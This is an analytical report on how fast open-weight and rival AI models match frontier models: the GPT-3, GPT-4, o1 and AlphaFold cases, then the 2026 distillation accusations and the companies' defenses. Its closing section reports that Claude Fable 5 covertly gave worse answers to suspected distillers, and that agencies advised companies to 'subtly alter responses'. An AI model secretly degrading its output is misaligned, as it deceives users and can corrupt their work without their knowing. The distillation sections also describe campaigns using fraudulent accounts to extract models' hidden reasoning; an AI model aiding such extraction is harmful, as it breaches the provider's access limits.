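Cybersecurity is the one area where a consistent set of tests shows that the lag for open-weight models has shrunk. Epoch AI's October figure of six to seven months comes from a different index than AISI's, so it does not show that the lag grew again. Open-weight models lagged by similar amounts on other skills. In September, Epoch AI found them about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test that uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

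Epoch AI's last general estimate stops in May, and the frontier has moved quickly since then. GPT-5.5 Pro led the index in April with 159. *The Epoch Brief* reported 166 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, just behind the leaders (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), and 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The frontier therefore gained about 15 points in under seven months, roughly twice its earlier pace. An open-weight model would have needed 166 in November to keep the gap at 8 points, and Kimi K3's preliminary score in July was 155.5. At the new pace, a steady six-month lag means a gap of about 13 points instead of 7.

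## GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1: how long rivals took to match them

Average lags don't account for how much followers knew about each model. OpenAI published a detailed account of GPT-3 in 2020, withheld the design of GPT-4 in 2023, and hid both the training method and the reasoning text of o1 in 2024. Open-weight developers still caught up faster each time, taking 23 months to match GPT-3, about 14 for GPT-4 and four to nine for o1. This is the opposite of what we would expect if disclosure decided the lag.

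That order does not prove that secrecy is useless. The cost of training, the supply of skilled people and the number of rivals all changed between 2020 and 2024, and any of those changes could hide an effect of disclosure. The details of each case give a better idea of what held followers back.

### GPT-3: a detailed paper and a two-year wait

GPT-3 was a language model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI described its architecture and training settings in a May 2020 paper, but kept the weights, training code and dataset private and sold access to the model as an online service.

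The fullest study of what rivals did next is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies that Ben Cottier finished in late 2022 after consulting about 30 experts. The lag depends on what counts as a match:

- **Seven months.** By December 2020, the British laboratory DeepMind had trained Gopher, a better model than GPT-3. It told the public a year later and never released the weights.
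- **23 months.** In May 2022, Meta released OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 deliberately. Its accuracy was about 2% lower on average across 14 benchmarks, just inside the margin that Cottier allowed. Researchers could apply to download the weights.

*OPT* (2022) explains that Meta built its models because companies offered a few large models as online services but gave nobody the full weights, which made those models hard to study.

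Most of the 23 months passed before Meta started. The project took about 78 days, including 33 days of training, and the paper came out four months after training ended, so work must have begun roughly 16 months after OpenAI published its paper. Only one other group, the volunteer research collective EleutherAI, clearly set out to copy GPT-3. It got as far as a model with 20 billion parameters, trained with about a third of GPT-3's compute.

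Cottier concludes that compute was the main obstacle and expertise the second. Waiting made both easier to overcome:

| Estimate (90% confidence interval) | GPT-3, 2020 | OPT-175B, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
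| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Much of the saving came from hardware. Meta used Nvidia's A100 chip, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100 that OpenAI used. Free software helped too, especially Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which splits a large model across many chips.

Skill and money can partly replace each other. Cottier's model of a project's compute bill can be written as

cost = *Q* × *C* × *K* × *D* / *U*

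*Q* is the compute in the final run and *C* is the rental price of a unit of compute. *K* is the whole project's compute as a multiple of the final run, *D* is the fraction of the rental price that the team actually pays, and *U* is the fraction of the chips' top speed that it achieves. For a copy of GPT-3, *Q* × *C* is about $0.82 million. With Cottier's illustrative values, two teams that know exactly the same published facts pay very different amounts:

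- A top laboratory owns its chips (*D* = 0.3), runs them at half speed (*U* = 0.5) and needs few experiments (*K* = 2). It pays about $1 million.
- A small, fairly experienced team rents chips (*D* = 0.63), runs them at 30% of top speed and makes more mistakes (*K* = 5). It pays about $8.6 million.

The absorptive capacity a group needed to replicate GPT-3 depended on its compute budget. Cottier estimates that a group with about $10 million for compute needed only about four people with two years' combined experience of training large models, and that with $2 million, only the best three to seven laboratories in the world could have done it.

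He also tried to estimate what disclosure was worth, which few other researchers have done:

| Information | Estimated effect | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings, which OpenAI published | Saved about 8% of the compute needed for a copy | 1–20% |
| The same settings | Saved EleutherAI one month | 0–3 months |
| Training code, which nobody had published | Cost EleutherAI two months | 1–6 months |
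| The same code | Cost Meta two weeks | 1–6 weeks |
| Large datasets and the code to prepare them, also unpublished | Cost EleutherAI four weeks | 1–10 weeks |

These are one researcher's best guesses, with wide ranges, but two weeks is a tiny part of Meta's 23 months. The missing code delayed EleutherAI about four times as long, presumably because it had fewer people who could write their own.

Publishing a general insight can be worth far more than publishing one model's settings. In March 2022, DeepMind researchers reported that developers had been building models that were too large for the amount of text they trained on. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so for GPT-3 it was

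6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

By DeepMind's formula, a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.17 trillion tokens should perform equally well, at a cost of

6 × 15 billion × 1.17 trillion ≈ 1.05 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

That is a saving of a third of the compute, compared with 8% from GPT-3's published settings. The finding came too late for OPT-175B, but it reduced the compute that everyone, including the leaders, needed for their next attempt.

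### GPT-4: fourteen months without a recipe

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and published test results but no details of its architecture, data or training method. Epoch AI estimates that training took 21 trillion trillion operations, nearly 70 times as many as GPT-3. Rivals trying to match it therefore faced much higher training costs than with GPT-3 and had no published method to follow.

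In May 2024, DeepSeek-V2 became the first Chinese model and the first open-weight model to match GPT-4. On Epoch AI's index, where GPT-4 scores 125.8, the leading rivals caught up as follows.

| Model | Developer | Released | Score | Months after GPT-4 | Training compute (trillion trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic, closed | February 29, 2024 | 126.6 | 11.5 | Not known |
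| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek, open-weight | May 7, 2024 | 125.5 | 14 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2-72B | Alibaba, open-weight | June 7, 2024 | 125.3 | 15 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta, open-weight | July 23, 2024 | 127.8 | 16 | 38 |

DeepSeek-V2 scored slightly below GPT-4, but the difference is well within the margin of error. TIME instead named Llama 3.1-405B as the open model that caught up, after 16 months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* also names Llama, based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. The choice between the two models changes the lag by only two months.

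The compute column shows that Meta used almost twice as much compute as OpenAI, while DeepSeek used about a twentieth as much. The two followers reached roughly the same score despite this 38-fold difference, which suggests that they did not both need OpenAI's particular method. DeepSeek found a much more efficient one, helped by a year's progress across the field. However, GPT-4's compute figure is an estimate, and a single index can miss areas where a smaller model is weaker.

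According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, so OpenAI's head start over DeepSeek-V2 was about 21 months rather than 14. The release date is still the better starting point for judging how fast knowledge spreads, because rivals had little to react to before then.

### o1 and R1: four months to a published recipe

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward, to teach the model to think before answering. It did not publish the method and showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text.

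DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, 4.3 months after o1-preview. It equaled o1-preview on several benchmarks, but it is less clear whether it had fully caught up. R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index, while the finished o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, scored 142.3. An updated R1 reached 141.8 on May 28, 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues, using their own tests, also found that the May version, not the original, closed the gap. On WeirdML, the original R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model but still fell short.

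Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek published both the weights and an account of how it had made the model. The recipe has six steps:

1. **Start with a strong ordinary model.** DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3, which it had already trained on a huge amount of text.
2. **Show it what good reasoning looks like.** The team trained the model on a few thousand examples with long, readable solutions.
3. **Let it practice.** The model attempted mathematics, coding and other problems with answers that a computer could check. Training made the reasoning behind correct answers more likely and the reasoning behind wrong ones less likely.
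4. **Collect the best work.** The improved model wrote solutions to many more problems. DeepSeek kept the good ones, added examples of everyday tasks and trained the model on the result, about 800,000 examples in all.
5. **Practice again on a wider range of requests.** This time the rewards also covered whether answers were helpful and harmless.
6. **Teach smaller models.** DeepSeek trained several smaller open-weight models on the same 800,000 examples.

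Step 3 does most of the work. For each problem, DeepSeek's method compares a group of attempts with each other:

adjustment = (attempt's reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and 4 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an adjustment of +1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem, so the developer needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

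DeepSeek had published this method in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. It also trained a version called R1-Zero, which skipped step 2 and learned to reason from practice alone, although its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. When OpenAI showed that the approach could work, DeepSeek already had the central technique and a strong model to apply it to.

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 took 3.4 trillion trillion operations to train and R1 took 4.0 trillion trillion in total, so the reasoning stages accounted for only about 15% of R1's total. Its guess for o1 is 40 trillion trillion, ten times as many as R1, but that assumes OpenAI built o1 on its GPT-4o model and used relatively little compute in the later stages. Epoch AI also warns that many claims about how cheaply DeepSeek trained R1 are overstated.

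Other companies moved quickly too. Alibaba released a preview of its reasoning model, QwQ, in November 2024. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced the basic idea within about two weeks of o1's announcement, though this is only hearsay. Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, until February 24, 2025, more than five months after o1-preview. If the story is true, Anthropic spent a small part of that time working out the idea and most of it building and testing a product, or on other priorities.

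DeepSeek's recipe for R1 is a rare test of whether disclosure helps followers catch up, because it gave them a full account to work from. Hugging Face began an open reproduction within days, and university researchers soon repeated the basic effect in small models trained on number puzzles. Matching R1's full performance took 3.3 months, until Alibaba's Qwen3 equaled its index score (139.4 against 139.3) on April 29, 2025. DeepSeek had needed 4.3 months to come close to o1-preview without a recipe.

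The recipe therefore seems to have saved a month at most. Even that may be too high, since Alibaba had started on reasoning models before R1 came out. But the estimate could also be too low, because Alibaba may have had its own reasons to wait until April, and DeepSeek may have had help beyond public information if, as American companies allege, it trained on their models' outputs.

### AlphaFold 2 and the value of knowing that something works

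DeepMind showed the results of AlphaFold 2 in a protein prediction contest in late 2020 and published the full method on July 15, 2021. On the same day, a team of academics published RoseTTAFold, which they had developed from an outline of DeepMind's approach.

According to Epoch AI, the academic team knew that AlphaFold 2 predicted a protein's shape in one continuous process, starting from a comparison of related proteins. They also knew that it used attention, a technique that lets a model weigh how much each part of its input matters to the others, and that its final component handled three-dimensional structure consistently however the protein was rotated. They did not know the detailed architecture, what errors DeepMind had trained the system to minimize, or its other training innovations.

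The outline and seven months of work were enough for a small academic team to come close to AlphaFold 2, but not to match it. On the contest's proteins, RoseTTAFold's predictions scored about 80 out of 100 for similarity to the true shape, and AlphaFold 2's scored about 90. The academics used roughly half as much training compute, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap came from missing information.

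The news itself probably helped rivals catch up, because it changed which projects seemed worth paying for. Suppose a laboratory could build a model for $50 million, and success would be worth $200 million. Before anyone has done it, managers give the project a 10% chance, for an expected loss of $30 million (0.1 × 200 − 50). After a rival succeeds, they give it an 80% chance, even without learning how the rival did it, and the expected gain is $110 million. Researchers who know that a solution exists also have a reason to keep going when an early attempt fails, since the cause is more likely to be a mistake than a dead end.

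GPT-3 gives the best evidence for this effect. Cottier argues that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build such a model, but did not appreciate how useful it would be or how predictably larger models would improve. DeepMind, which had been watching this area more closely, produced a better model in seven months. Google took an estimated 18 months with PaLM. Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both labs' work by six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

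That guess may be too high for DeepMind, since rivals already close to an idea gain less from hearing that it works. A DeepMind researcher told Cottier that the Gopher team had started scaling up language models before GPT-3 came out, and that the news gave the project an extra push.

Interest in GPT-3 surged when OpenAI let outsiders use it and they began posting examples of what it could do, rather than when the paper appeared. By selling a product, a company can give rivals all the information they need to start a competing project, even if it hides the model's architecture.

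Only secrecy about a model's existence would prevent this. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind held back Gopher's for nine. He thinks both delays slowed rivals significantly, but he did not calculate by how much. Longer delays would be expensive for a company that needs customers.

### Does disclosure explain the differences?

Comparing the four cases shows no sign that rivals took longer when they were told less.

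| Model | What the leader disclosed at first | Fastest closed or academic rival considered here | Open-weight match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Results, architecture and training settings | 7 months (Gopher) | 23 months (OPT-175B) |
| AlphaFold 2 | Results and an outline of the design | About 7 months (RoseTTAFold, close but not equal) | Not applicable |
| GPT-4 | Results | 11.5 months (Claude 3 Opus) | 14–16 months |
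| o1 | Results and the general approach | 5.4 months (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 4.3 months on several tests, 8.5 overall |

Almost everything else changed too, mostly in ways that would speed up followers. In 2020, few people had trained a model with billions of parameters. By 2024, many companies had teams that did it routinely, along with better chips and free software. Only Meta and EleutherAI deliberately tried to copy GPT-3, while several major developers rushed to build reasoning models. These changes would have shortened the lag even if OpenAI's growing secrecy was lengthening it.

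The advances also differed in size. A rival that wanted to match GPT-4 early had to pay for a far larger training run or find a much more efficient method, while a company with a good model needed one more stage of training to match o1. Of the three OpenAI models, only GPT-4 took closed rivals close to a year to match, and either its secrecy or its scale could be the reason.

With so few cases, we can't separate these explanations by comparing the totals. Evidence from within a single case is more useful, and it points to a modest effect. Cottier estimates that the missing code would have saved Meta two weeks and EleutherAI two months. Alibaba matched R1 about a month faster than DeepSeek had approached o1. Full disclosure therefore probably saves a capable follower between a few weeks and a couple of months.

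The saving can't be much larger because the 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 already included collecting examples, training the model and testing it. A follower with OpenAI's complete recipe would still have had to do all three, which leaves little time for disclosure to save. Even so, a saving of one month would be almost a quarter of the lag.

Disclosure seems to matter more for how many developers can follow than for how soon the first one arrives. EleutherAI gained more than Meta from what others published. The effect is greatest when a follower releases its weights, because users then need neither the recipe nor the money to train the model. After the releases of OPT-175B and BLOOM (an open model from an international research project), Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of people had the skill and resources to run a model like GPT-3 themselves. Generating 150 million words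 cost about $240 with a private copy of BLOOM and $4,000 through OpenAI's service. He was 85% confident that no university, tiny company or independent group had built such a model on its own over the same two years.

### A gap that opens and closes

Cloutier and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, see a cycle. One company develops a new kind of model, sells it widely and jumps ahead. Rivals work out what it did, build their own versions and close the gap, and then another advance reopens it. Cloutier's team divides the years since 2022 into three eras and tests each era's models on the benchmarks people cared about at the time.

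| Era | First closed model | Open-weight model that caught up | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | Updated R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic (long tasks using computer tools) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |

The first figure counts from March 2023, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The lag halved in each era, and the starting gap also shrank, from 35.8 points for Meta's Llama-2-70B in the first era to 12.1 points for R1 in the second, on a scale where the best model of an era scores 100.

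The cycle describes what happened well, but the halving of the lag is less certain. It rests on three lags, and the first depends heavily on which tests are used. On Epoch AI's index, the Chinese open-weight model Yi-34B had already matched GPT-3.5 Turbo by November 2023, after about eight months. If so, the first era's lag was about the same as the second's. The last lag also depends on which model began the agentic era. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better than Claude Opus 4.5 on the SemiAnalysis tests, and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2.

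Smaller advances at the frontier may also explain part of the trend. Cloutier and colleagues report that leading companies released a new model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 in the second and every 51 in the third. The lags in the table equal about 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 releases, so followers caught up in fewer months but were still two or three models behind. If each new model is a smaller advance than the last, matching it should take less time, even if knowledge is not spreading any faster.

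Rivals also found it easier to catch up in 2023 and 2024 because the leaders advanced the frontier slowly. OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mainly to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, and DeepSeek-V3 had matched GPT-4o by December 2024.

Benchmark scores may overstate how far the gap has closed. Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's tests, but SemiAnalysis staff still preferred Fable 5 for everyday work. They attribute this to Anthropic's better software and to the limits of benchmarks, including tuning to public tests.

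### Leaders publish less, followers share more

In 2022, Cottier gave a 70% chance that OpenAI, Google and DeepMind would publish less about their language models. He expected them to want to protect their lead and commercial secrets, avoid regulators' attention and limit misuse. As he predicted, OpenAI published less about GPT-4 and o1.

Meta took longer to change course. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, defended open models in a July 2024 essay, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". According to Epoch AI, by April 2026 the company was reportedly planning to keep the weights of its next main model private, although it also said it would eventually offer open versions.

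By contrast, some Chinese companies became more open after R1. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. But Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024, while releasing most of the others.

Followers could speed each other up by sharing their work, and leaders can't easily stop them. Cottier describes a "diffusion cascade", in which other groups' datasets, tools and smaller models gradually fill in what a leader has kept secret. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, sees something similar in China, where many laboratories build on each other's published innovations. In Silicon Valley, he writes, researchers at rival companies swap technical secrets informally after work. He expects breakthroughs to spread faster in China because everyone can see them.

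Neither change has had a clear effect on the catch-up lag. Followers did not fall further behind after the leaders' retreat in March 2023. Epoch AI found that between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models lagged by seven months on average, with a range from four months to the 14 it took to match GPT-4. On some measures, the lag did shrink after January 2025, as would be expected if openness among followers had worked. In the tests by Cloutier and colleagues, it fell from 8.5 months in the reasoning era to 4.8 in the agentic era, and AISI's estimate for hacking skills fell from 6–10 months to 4–7. But the faster pace of releases could explain part of the fall, and in February 2026 Lambert thought the overall gap was holding steady at about six months.

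The two changes may be partly canceling each other out. Leading American companies have far more money, compute and user data than open-weight developers, and Lambert had expected their lead to grow. He suggests that extra compute may bring diminishing returns, and that followers improve partly by training on the leaders' outputs. Sharing among Chinese companies could also be helping followers keep up. Nobody has yet separated these effects, so we can't tell from the trend in the lag how much openness helped.

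The clearest change is in the number of followers. By early 2026, Lambert counted only four substantial providers of closed models, while the open-weight market was so crowded that most new models attracted hardly any users.

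## Training on a rival's outputs

A company can hide how it built a model, but it has to sell access to earn money, and its customers can keep the answers. A follower that collects enough answers can train its own model to give similar ones. This is called distillation. In 2026, American companies and security agencies accused Chinese developers of doing it on a huge scale.

### How distillation works

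Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. The procedure has four steps:

1. The student's developer writes a large set of questions or tasks.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows.
3. It discards bad answers, such as code that fails its tests.
4. It trains the student to write the same answers to the same questions.

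In the last step, the developer scores the student on how likely it was to write each word the teacher wrote:

loss = −(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*(word *t* | question and earlier words)

*T* is the number of words in the teacher's answer, and *p* is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next word. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the loss. If the student gives the teacher's next word a probability of 0.1, the word adds 2.3 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the word adds only 0.7.

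A company that distills its own model can train the new model to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which contain more information than the word the teacher chose. Rivals usually see only the text. The industry calls both methods distillation, including in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies.

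A rival's model can supply rewards and practice tasks as well as answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade work against a marking scheme, which produces the rewards needed for reinforcement learning. Other developers may use a strong model to write tens of thousands of practice tasks.

### What outputs contain that papers leave out

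A model that repairs software well has learned when to open another file and when to abandon a fix that isn't working. Its developer may have spent months of trial and error on the training that produced these habits, without knowing which part was responsible. No paper could explain the habits fully, but they show in the model's outputs, so a student model can learn them by imitation. Distillation is therefore one of the few ways to send something like tacit knowledge over the internet.

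The follower can copy the rival model's behavior but not the method that produced it, so it still doesn't know how to make the next improvement. For this reason, Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks distillation mainly helps followers catch up, and that they would need new ideas of their own to overtake the leader.

Leaders can make copying harder, but they can't prevent it. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) points out that any customer, including a legitimate one, can turn a model's answers into training data. A commenter on *How to catch a distilled model* saw no practical difference between selling a model's outputs and selling its weights, "other than a four month lag."

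Distilling a frontier model mostly helps followers, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from, whereas a published method helps the leader too.

### How much it is worth

The clearest public figures come from DeepSeek's distilled versions of R1, which it built from Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. Ho compares their scores on school competition problems (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

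| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are those a model uses for each word, and R1 has far more in total. The 7B model scored nearly as well as R1 on MATH, but 24 points lower on AIME and 22 points lower on GPQA. Guessing gives 25% on GPQA, which offers four choices per question, so the smallest model had kept little of R1's scientific ability. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad skills.

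The reduction in compute also depends on the test. Ho estimates that the distilled models reached their GPQA scores with several times less pretraining compute (the compute for learning from general text) than ordinary models need, and their MATH scores with more than a hundred times less. A follower that wants one narrow skill can therefore gain much more than one that wants a good all-round model.

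The evidence on broad ability is thinner. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so it could have reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models may be several times smaller than the models they learned from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models do much worse than the larger models on some tests, especially those that require recalling many facts.

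Ho guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs severalfold, but not tenfold. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and distillation makes that compute go four times as far, the effective gap shrinks from tenfold to 2.5-fold. That is a large gain, though Ho calls the evidence patchy.

Copying a model doesn't take much data. R1 can be distilled with about 4 billion tokens, less than 0.04% of the 11 trillion that Hugging Face used to train SmolLM3. Ho notes that MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens from Claude.

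### Why the student still has to practice

Imitation works best when the student faces the same situations as the teacher. On a long task, the student soon makes a mistake that the teacher would not have made, and the teacher's answers don't show how to recover from it. Small differences in accuracy also add up over many steps. A teacher that gets each of 100 steps right 99.5% of the time finishes the task without error in 61% of attempts, while a student that gets each step right 98% of the time does so in 13%.

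Reinforcement learning addresses this by having the student practice the tasks itself. Ho, citing Lambert, argues that a model usually needs a lot of this practice to reason well across many kinds of task. The follower has to build realistic practice environments and run the student in them many thousands of times, which takes engineers and chips.

The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that a student model's ability depends partly on how much compute its developer has to train it and how many outputs the developer collects. So distillation reduces the absorptive capacity a follower needs, but a beginner still could not build Kimi K3 from Claude's answers alone.

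### The accusations

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in January 2025 there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, as Wildeford recalls in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. The company made a similar accusation against Alibaba in June.

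| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | What it was trying to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading |

These are minimum figures that cover different periods. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, warns that nobody has independently verified them. DeepSeek's total is under 1% of the 16 million, and less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to distill R1 into smaller models. If Anthropic found most of the traffic, Claude's answers can only have been a small part of DeepSeek's training data, although a few good grades or reasoning examples may have a disproportionately large effect.

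Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's copying campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The follower therefore began copying the leader's latest capabilities within a day, and the rest of its lag came from training and testing.

In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and said the government was finding the "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones.

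The US government made its fullest case in September, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu AI took billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say it greatly shortened development times.

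The advisory gives little public evidence for these claims, and its timeline is hard to follow. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek had released the first versions of both by January 2025. Most of the listed models, though not GPT-4 and GPT-4o, came out too late to have contributed to the original R1. Claude 3.7 came out in February, and GPT-5 in August, after the stated period had ended. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3.

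Later that month, OpenAI made a new accusation in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which described an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The company had traced the campaign back to early July and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot, but it offered no hard evidence for that link, according to Johnson (2026) in CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

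### The replies

DeepSeek addressed the earliest charge in 2025, when its researchers told the referees reviewing its R1 paper for *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so some copying may have been accidental. Any developer that trains on recent web text has the same problem.

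Alibaba has denied a separate American allegation about its supply of chips. The Chinese government responded to the September accusations by threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, as Martindale reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

Some of the strongest objections have come from outside China. When Anthropic made its first accusations, Fortune (2026) described a debate over where theft ends and normal industry practice begins. Leading companies routinely distill their own models, which they trained on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. CyberScoop's coverage of the charge against Moonshot made a similar point about ownership (Johnson's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026).

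The companies' best answer is that their customers agree not to train competing models on the outputs. No American law specifically prohibits distillation, so the legal case rests largely on those contracts and on the alleged use of false accounts. But whether a company broke a contract is a separate question from how much the copying improved its models, which matters more for the lag.

### How much of the progress does it explain?

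A joint report in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI depends on capabilities taken from American models through distillation. Anthropic also says that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on such copying. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, claims more narrowly that distillation helps China "remain an even faster follower."

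Fedasiuk, who supports sanctions for fraud, thinks Washington overstates how much distillation helps Chinese labs. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and describes Moonshot's use of many cooperating agents as the company's own invention. He expects that ending distillation would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress.

The timing of China's gains supports him, because most of them came before most of the alleged copying. By SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models narrowed from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies say the campaigns began in late 2024, and most of the exchanges Anthropic has reported came later. But earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have widened further without the later campaigns. SCSP also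 warns that benchmark scores cannot show whether gains came from Chinese engineering or from distillation.

Uneven skills can also be evidence that a model was trained on a rival's outputs. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but averaged 32.2% on Chrome browser attacks in tests by the British and American testing institutes, compared with 76.2% for the best American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained mostly on Claude's answers about programming and general knowledge. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so the training data would lack examples of those skills. The institutes switched off such filters when they tested the American models.

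This explanation is plausible, but Moonshot may simply have put less work into hacking. Anthropic also says in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that Zhipu AI did distill the hacking skills of leading American models. If so, filters did not keep those skills out of reach.

The people making the strongest claims have something to gain from them. Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese models and campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports. It argues that people who don't know about distillation wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that export controls have failed. The security agencies may have better evidence than they can publish, but their advisory includes no estimate of how far behind the six companies would be without distillation.

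Judging by the public evidence, distillation probably helps the best followers more than any published recipe does, because it saves them compute as well as time. It's much less likely to be the main reason China caught up as far as it did.

### What companies have done about it

The most valuable thing to protect is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anthropic tested this by training student models on the outputs of Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on a standard software-repair benchmark, while one trained only on summaries scored 71.8%, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, also stresses the importance of protecting exact reasoning.

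Both companies report large improvements:

- **Anthropic** limits access to Claude's reasoning, blocks attempts to extract it and closes accounts. In October, it said that early evidence showed distillers collecting 90% to 99% less data.
- **OpenAI** tested how often attackers could recover hidden reasoning from earlier in a conversation. The success rate fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, as O’Shei reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026).

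These defenses have drawbacks. Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, which it describes as a meaningful loss of revenue. It says its filter wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 requests, but some legitimate customers still have to change their software. O'Shei objects that customers need to read a model's reasoning to notice when an automated task is going wrong.

Secret countermeasures have caused the most trouble. Anthropic at first quietly gave worse answers when it suspected someone was distilling Claude Fable 5. Researchers complained that this could corrupt their experiments without their knowing. In June, Anthropic apologized and said it would openly switch such requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, according to AI Brief's *Anthropic reverses Claude Fable's invisible anti-distillation guardrail* (2026). Three months later, the security agencies advised companies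 to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, much as Anthropic had done.

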